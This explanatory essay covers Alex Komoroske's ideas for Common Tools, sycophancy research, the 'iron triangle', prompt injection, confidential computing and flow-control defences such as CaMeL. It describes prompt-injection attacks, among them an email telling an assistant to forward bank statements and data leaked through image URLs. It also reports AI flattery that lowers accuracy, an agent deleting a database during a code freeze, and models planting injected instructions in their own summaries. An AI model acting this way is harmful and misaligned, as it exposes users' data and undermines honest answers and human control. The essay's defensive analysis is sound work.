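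His alternative is the shared workspace that Common Tools is building, which he calls a "coactive fabric". Either the person or the AI could add detail to a note, link it to another note or attach a small piece of software to it. The workspace would still include chatbots, but he imagines people creating several with different roles, such as a therapist and a boss, instead of one that knows everything.

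Warzel was uneasy about how personal such software would be, since in his experience personalisation usually means a company is optimising something. Komoroske said it depends on whether the software is built to manipulate you into clicking on ads or grows out of what you are trying to do. Asked for an existing example, he chose HyperCard, an old program for making linked stacks of cards, which the makers of the game *Myst* used. He also mentioned spreadsheets, though he admitted they intimidate people. Both are open-ended tools, and he expects LLMs to let nearly everyone make software of this kind.

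Programmers already have something close to a shared workspace with an LLM. Coding agents such as Claude Code work directly on a programmer's files, and Komoroske said he had made small tools for himself with LLMs. By late 2026 such agents can work for long periods without a new message, so he was right that chat would not remain the main way to use LLMs for complex work. But much of this progress has gone towards delegation, where the user hands over a task and returns for the result, which is closer to having a butler than to sharing a workspace.

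Komoroske was sceptical of delegation in 2025. He retold a newspaper columnist's story, though he wasn't sure of the exact details, about asking OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs. The agent bought expensive ones, which arrived at the columnist's door. He argued that each further improvement in reliability takes more work and is worth less, so even an agent that is right 99.999% of the time isn't good enough to make $5,000 purchases. This standard seems too strict. People let human assistants spend their money, and assistants make mistakes more often than that. Spending limits and confirmation requests can make occasional errors acceptable, and a programmer can usually undo an agent's changes to a file.

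### Flattery

Sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with and flatter their users, is a hard case for Komoroske because people like it. In 2025 OpenAI made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, which Shipper attributed to the company relying too much on users' immediate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Shipper was reassured that users revolted against the change, as they never had over Facebook's feed. He thought people treat a chatbot somewhat like a person and want its praise to be earned.

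Komoroske agreed only about egregious flattery. He admitted that he likes Claude partly because it tells him "what an astute observation" when he tries out ideas. "I don't want to want that, but that's what I want", he said.

An experiment supports both of them. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. One version had instructions to be accurate and independent, one to flatter mildly, and one to flatter strongly, while the fourth had no special instructions. On a five-point scale, people rated the independent version 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the version instructed to flatter strongly. They were also less satisfied with the independent version than with any other.

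The flattering versions scored no better than the ordinary one, so people seem to reward flattery only up to a point, as Shipper hoped. But the ordinary model was already quite sycophantic. In a separate test where a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the independent version finished with 82% of its answers correct, the ordinary one with 60% and the most flattering one with 9%.

Naveed and Fain warn that their instructions changed the model's tone as well as how often it agreed. People may have disliked the independent version's tone rather than its disagreement. If so, a warmer but equally honest assistant might give people what they want and what they want to want.

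Many people choose a sycophantic AI even when they have alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. A company that offered only sycophantic AI would still be ignoring the preferences of nearly half the participants.

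Users may not easily see the harm. In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI. Those who got the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated its replies 9% higher in quality.

In a three-week study of 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues also found that users of the sycophantic AI ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with others. They also kept finding the AI more helpful. These users might well recommend it to a friend, so it could pass Komoroske's test for resonance while making their lives a little worse.

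His other remedies don't help much here either. A paying subscriber can enjoy flattery as much as a free user, and so can someone whose data is completely private.

### Who decides what a person intends

An assistant could ask its users whether they want flattery and keep to the answer, but what they want may change. Someone might ask for blunt criticism in January and want comfort in March, after a bad week. The January request may be the considered one, or the person may have learned since then that blunt criticism makes them give up. An assistant that always follows the latest request goes back to giving people what they want in the moment, while one that keeps to the old request holds them to what they used to want.

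The higher desire shouldn't obviously take priority. The philosopher Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt in 1975 that a desire about desires is still a desire, and needs some further claim to authority. Vanity or guilt also leads people to say they want things they don't pursue. Every's summary of the Shipper interview describes AI that nudges users towards who they want to become, but a nudge towards an ideal that the user has quietly abandoned is hard to tell from paternalism.

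Komoroske gave Shipper no rule for such cases. The approach that best fits his views would be to show people which intentions the software is acting on, let them change these at any time, and ask them when a conflict has serious consequences. This would help, but an LLM that helps people put their goals into words can also influence those goals. The Bing experiment also suggests that many people won't change a setting even when they would prefer the alternative, so Common Tools would decide much of this for its users by choosing the defaults.

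## How Common Tools proposes to let software share personal data safely

Komoroske's plan starts from a limit he calls the "iron triangle". He told Shipper in July 2025 that a safe system can have any two of untrusted code, sensitive data and network access, but not all three. He uses "untrusted code" to mean software that nobody has decided to trust. If such a program can also read private data and use the internet, it can find someone's bank login and send it to a thief.

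| Kind of software | Untrusted code | Sensitive data | Network access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | Yes | No | Yes |
| Phone app | No | Yes | Yes |
| Older desktop program | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A web page can safely run a stranger's code because it starts with no data about the visitor. A phone app can read photos and contacts, but Apple has to approve it first, and Komoroske objects that Apple also takes 30% of sales. Older desktop programs had all three, so installing one was riskier. Shipper pointed out that Windows still had a thriving software market. Komoroske agreed, so the triangle describes what is safe, and people may still accept software that isn't.

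The rule is also a simplification, because web pages hold sensitive data once people type it in, and Apple's reviewers miss things. But engineers do use rules of this kind. Chrome, where Komoroske worked for years, has a "Rule of Two" for its own code. Chrome for Developers' *Coding Outside the Sandbox* summarises it as no more than two of unsafe data, unsafe code and unsafe process.

Network access is all or nothing in the triangle, and Common Tools wants to change that. Suppose a system could let a program read someone's calendar and contact an airline, but stop it from sending the calendar anywhere else. People could then run a stranger's program on their own data without trusting the stranger.

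### Why text is dangerous too

Software built on an LLM can do harm because of the text it reads, even if all its code is trustworthy. In 2025 Willison named a "lethal trifecta" of risks, which Risky Business' *The lethal trifecta of AI risks* (2026) lists as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and external communication. The trifecta resembles Komoroske's triangle, with untrusted text in place of untrusted code.

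Komoroske thinks LLMs make all text effectively executable, so for an LLM that can use tools, the two warnings are nearly the same. The usual remedy for untrusted code is to review it before anyone installs it, as Apple does with apps. That doesn't work for text, because nobody can review every email before an assistant reads it.

Prompt injection, Willison's name for an attack on applications built on LLMs, exploits this. An LLM receives its user's request and the material it needs as one stream of text. If someone asks for a summary of their inbox, and one email contains an instruction to forward all bank statements to a certain address, the model may treat that instruction as part of its task.

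Komoroske compared this to SQL injection, an older attack on databases that he called child's play. An attacker types text into a web form, and the database runs it as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent this because database commands have a strict grammar. They can mark the characters that have a special meaning, or send the typed text separately from the command. Ordinary language has no such grammar. An instruction can be polite, indirect or in any language, so a list of forbidden characters won't catch it.

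Sander Schulhoff, who studies attacks on AI systems, says filters that look for suspicious text help only against careless attackers. In *Sander Schulhoff 2.0*, an episode of Lenny's Podcast, he said that a determined person who can trick GPT-5 will easily trick the filter too.

The harm from a successful attack depends on what the model can do. A chatbot with no tools can only give a bad answer, but one that can send email can permanently expose private records. Loading an image is also enough to leak data, because an attacker can get the model to request a cat photo from a web address that contains the stolen data. Whoever runs that site can then read the data.

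Komoroske was particularly worried about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting LLMs to other services. Anthropic first gave Claude about a dozen approved connections, an approach he compared to Apple's App Store. He thought this didn't address the problem, because a legitimate service can still deliver a malicious message. For example, if an assistant reads support tickets created from complaints on a company's website, any customer can send it a message. Some programmers replied that people should use MCP only with material they trust. He compared this to telling people not to clean their ears with cotton swabs, which many do anyway.

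### Attacks and honest mistakes

The agent that bought expensive eggs did so without being attacked, though its user had asked it only to find cheap ones. Komoroske called it overeager. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, reports a worse case from one of its events, in which an agent deleted a commercial database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything.

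Limiting where data can go wouldn't have prevented either mistake. The grocery service was supposed to receive the order, and the database agent could make its mistake without sending data anywhere. Preventing such mistakes requires limits on what an agent may do without asking.

They also require different arithmetic. Komoroske considered 99.999% accuracy too low for an agent making $5,000 purchases. At that rate, the agent would make about ten mistakes in a million purchases, or $50,000 of unwanted goods out of $5 billion spent. A company could refund all of it with 0.001% of its sales.

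His conclusion is much stronger when someone is trying to cause the mistake. An attacker can try different wordings until one works, then send it to everybody. An average error rate, such as one bad purchase in 100,000, is a poor guide to how often that message will succeed, so a model can be extremely reliable in ordinary use and still be unsafe when it reads a stranger's email.

### His forecast about prompt injection

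Komoroske told Shipper that within six months to a year, everyone in the industry would know what prompt injection was. He thought there had been no large attack yet only because few ordinary people had connected these tools to their data. Rachitsky repeated that explanation on his podcast in December 2025.

The forecast was broadly right. In early 2026 many people installed OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its user's computer and can control other applications. MITRE (2026), a non-profit research organisation, investigated attacks on OpenClaw and listed prompt injection among the common techniques. Krebs on Security (2026) described an experiment in which the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly showed how easily an attacker could spread a harmful add-on through OpenClaw's public library of "skills". An agent with such an add-on has all three corners of the iron triangle.

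In June 2026, *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast for AI engineers, called prompt injection "suddenly the talk of the town". But it attributed the interest to the US government's export controls on two Anthropic models, not to the wave of attacks on ordinary users that Komoroske had expected.

He also said that solving the problem would take a different architecture, not just a better model. An OpenAI report that Willison wrote about in 2026 supports this view. It described models in training that had deliberately subverted themselves. When an agent is running out of room for text, it summarises its work and continues from the summary, and these models had put injected instructions in their own summaries. A defence that treats only outside text as untrusted would miss those instructions, but a rule about where data may go would apply no matter who wrote them.

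### The proposed design

The design that Komoroske outlined to Shipper has four parts:

1. The user's data is private to the user, who holds the keys to it.
2. Open-source software works on the data inside a protected machine in the cloud.
3. The machine's hardware signs a statement of which software it is running, so outsiders can check it.
4. Rules attached to the data limit where each item may go.

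The second part uses confidential computing. Normally, an engineer at a cloud company can in theory read the memory of a customer's running program. In confidential mode, the processor keeps that memory encrypted. Komoroske had explained the idea a year earlier in his public weekly notes, Bits and Bobs. *Confidential computing is a quiet revolution* (2024) compares such a machine to an embassy, one country's territory inside another, and puts the loss of speed at only 1–2%.

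The design uses remote attestation to let users check what the software does with their data, which they can't do with encryption alone. The hardware produces a signed statement containing a fingerprint of the software it started, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. Anyone can calculate the fingerprint of the published version and compare the two. Komoroske thinks this solves a coordination problem, because people who don't know or trust each other can share one central server if they can all check that it runs the agreed program.

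This part of the plan has precedents. Signal has used remote attestation since 2017, and Apple has used a similar check since 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone.

Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether the program is safe. If the published version has a flaw, every machine running it will correctly report that it is running that version. Each update also has a new fingerprint, so somebody has to review the code each time.

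Personal data leaves the protected machine if the LLM runs elsewhere. If the software sends someone's diary to a model on OpenAI's ordinary servers, for example, the user has to rely on OpenAI's promise about what happens to it. Komoroske wrote in a 2024 note that Nvidia's H100 chips, which many AI companies use, also have a confidential mode. An open-weight model could therefore run inside the protected system. To use a leading closed model in the same way, Common Tools would need its maker's cooperation.

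### What the rules are meant to protect

Komoroske takes his idea of privacy from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who calls it contextual integrity. In her theory, whether sharing information is appropriate depends on who it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which they share it. A patient expects a doctor to tell a specialist about an illness, but not to tell the patient's employer.

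He contrasted this with the narrower views of lawyers, who ask whether the user agreed to the terms, and engineers, who ask whether the data is encrypted. His own experience with ChatGPT shows why neither is enough. When it introduced a memory feature, he asked it what it knew about him. It mentioned his interest in systems and the name of his startup, then gave the startup's starting salary. He had asked it for advice about a signing bonus six months earlier.

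He was startled because the salary had moved from one conversation into another where it didn't belong. Encryption would have made no difference, since nobody else saw the figure, and he had presumably accepted OpenAI's terms.

His second example is hypothetical but more serious. Someone uses an AI as a therapist and talks about feeling insecure around a colleague. Later they use the same AI to show their boss some work, and it mentions the insecurity. Komoroske said this wouldn't happen with a human therapist, who never comes to the office. Shipper replied that friends know which secrets to keep around which people, and that ChatGPT may already do this to some extent. He is probably right, and better models may do it better. But the user would be relying on the model to judge correctly every time what to reveal, and a prompt injection could override that judgment.

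### How contextual flow control would work

Komoroske uses the term "contextual flow control" for having the system enforce such expectations. In Bits and Bobs' *New laws of physics for software* (September 2024), he described it as combining Nissenbaum's idea with information flow control, a mathematical method about 50 years old for tracking data as it passes through a program. He said Facebook uses the method internally.

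In a simple version of information flow control, every item has a label listing who may receive it. When a program combines two items, the result may go only to recipients on both lists. Suppose a calendar's label is {user, airline} and a medical note's is {user, doctor}. A summary of both has the label {user}, so the system won't send it to the airline, whatever the program's author intended and whatever instructions the LLM received in an email.

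A second kind of label can record whether an item came from a trustworthy source. The system could then prevent a stranger's text from determining where a payment goes.

Komoroske compares his version to type checking, in which a programming tool rejects some faulty programs before they run. His tool would reject a program that could send data where the data's owner doesn't want it to go. He expects LLMs to make this practical because they are good at reading an error message, changing the program and trying again. That may be the best reason to think an old idea could succeed now. In 2012, Arden, George and colleagues at Cornell University designed an architecture that would let people who don't trust each other share code that uses data from several owners. Few developers adopted it, probably in part because labelling everything takes a lot of work.

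The simple version is also too strict. To arrange a meeting, an assistant must check its user's private calendar and tell a stranger when the user is free. Under the rule above, the free times have the same label as the calendar, so the assistant can't send them. Somebody has to write an exception that releases free times but not the names of appointments. A useful system will need many exceptions, and a mistake in any of them can leak data.

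It isn't clear who would write the rules. Most people won't, and developers have an interest in permissive ones. An LLM could write them from what it knows about the user, but it could misjudge what the user expects, or an attacker could influence it. The mathematics can guarantee that software follows a rule, but not that the rule matches what a person would find appropriate, and Komoroske's therapist example depends on that match.

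### Tests on AI agents

Other researchers have tested the underlying method. In 2025 a team from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich built CaMeL, which splits an agent's work between two LLMs. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads emails and documents but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the rules before every action.

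Suppose the user asks the agent to send Bob a document he requested in a meeting. A malicious line in the meeting notes can't add a new step, because the program already exists. The line might still replace Bob's address with the attacker's, so the system also checks whether the recipient is allowed to have the document.

The team tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and workplace chat, with attacks planted in the material the agent reads. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with a proof that the attacks couldn't change its actions or send data where the rules forbade. The same kind of agent without protection completed 84%. That is a modest loss in exchange for a guarantee, though CaMeL also needed nearly three times as much text processing. It can't stop an attacker from making a summary false if the false summary doesn't cause a forbidden action.

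Willison called CaMeL a promising new direction. FIDES, which Microsoft researchers built the same year, also labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness, and can hide untrusted text from the LLM that makes the plan. *Data Flow Control*, from Columbia University's DAPLab, argues that the underlying system should perform such checks. Access control moved from individual applications to databases in much the same way.

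These results make Komoroske's general approach credible, but his plan is more ambitious. The tests used a fixed set of tools and rules that researchers had written for the purpose. Common Tools would have to cover software that strangers or LLMs write for each user.

An easier option is to give up some capability. *MCP Colors* (Willison, 2025) describes a proposal by the programmer Tim Kellogg to mark each tool red if it exposes an agent to untrusted instructions and blue if it can do something critical. The agent then avoids using red and blue tools together. Anyone could adopt this today, but an assistant that can't act on anything in an email would be much less useful.

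### Whether people will care

Shipper doubted that users care how any of this works. He said cryptocurrency was supposed to let people avoid trusting a company, but they loved it when Coinbase offered to look after their coins. Komoroske agreed that a product for people who put security first would have a tiny audience. He compared such a product to Mastodon, a social network with no central owner, which he finds pure but finicky. He would rather follow Bluesky. Its users may know only that a certain billionaire doesn't own it, but its technology still lets them move their accounts.

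Komoroske thinks people care about security but don't have the words for it. When something new seems creepy, they ask a friend who knows more about technology. The friend has read an article by someone who has checked the code, so most users can rely on the checks without understanding them. He expects the first customers to be tinkerers who come for software they can't get elsewhere, not privacy enthusiasts.

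Most people came to trust Signal this way, and it is a reasonable answer as long as someone competent does the checking. Bluesky is a less reassuring example because its open design has not spread control very far. Its users can move their data, but most keep it on the company's servers.

### Keeping data on one's own devices

Shipper also suggested that files on his own computer give him total control. Local-first software works this way, storing the main copy of a person's data on their devices. Komoroske admires the movement but sees two difficulties. Developers struggle to keep data consistent across devices when any of them may be offline, and a user who is out with a phone can't reach files on a laptop that is switched off at home.

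These difficulties are real but not decisive. The 2019 essay that popularised the term, from the research lab Ink & Switch, already allowed for servers that hold extra copies of the data and pass changes between devices. If those copies are encrypted, the server's owner can't read them. LLMs are a bigger obstacle, because the best ones are much too large to run on a laptop and have to process the data in readable form. Anyone who wants their assistant to use a strong model must therefore trust a machine they don't own, and confidential computing is a sensible way to reduce how much trust that requires.

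### Trusting the chip makers

Confidential computing replaces trust in the cloud company with trust in chipmakers, mainly Intel, AMD and Nvidia. Komoroske overstated its protection when he told Shipper that even someone with physical access to the machine couldn't look inside. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost under $1,000, they placed a device between a server's processor and memory and extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems. With the right key, an attacker can forge the signed statement that remote attestation depends on.

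The chip makers say they don't claim that their products resist physical attacks of this kind. A remote hacker can't carry out such an attack, but data centre staff could, and protecting users from those staff is a large part of the design's purpose.

Komoroske was more careful in 2024. In his note on confidential computing, he wrote that the guarantee "is not absolute", just as a host country can force its way into an embassy. He argued that making an intrusion vastly more expensive still matters, and that the hardware will improve as more valuable work depends on it, as the secure parts of phones did. "Confidential Computing's Inconvenient Truth", on the security blog Unmitigated Risk (2026), is a critical account of the technology's flaws. The blog's author supports the technology, and still calls attestation an important tool in *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have*.

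That seems the right judgment for most personal data. An attacker who needs to get into a data centre and open a server will not do it for one person's calendar. But Common Tools hopes to store the private data of millions of people, and that would be worth a physical attack.

### What Common Tools has built

When Shipper asked about contextual flow control in July 2025, Komoroske said it was "still very fuzzy" and declined to go into detail. Every also wrote that his "coactive fabric" was not yet fully defined.

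The company was writing software by then. According to a profile by Exceeds AI, a service that analyses programmers' work, a Common Tools engineer contributed to one of the company's code repositories up to August 2025. The contributions included tools for editing small programs called recipes, a way for AI agents to run code, and a connection to Google accounts through OAuth. Common Tools was therefore getting some of its data with Google's permission, like the startups Komoroske had described to Shipper.

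In February 2026, Garfield introduced Komoroske's work as a "vision" and listed confidential computing and ownership of context among the topics, but did not list a product that listeners could try. Common Tools does not appear to have released a finished product or a full specification of contextual flow control. Other companies already use the protected hardware and the signed statements. Komoroske would still have to invent the rules for deciding where a person's data may go, and he has said less about how they would work than about the other parts.
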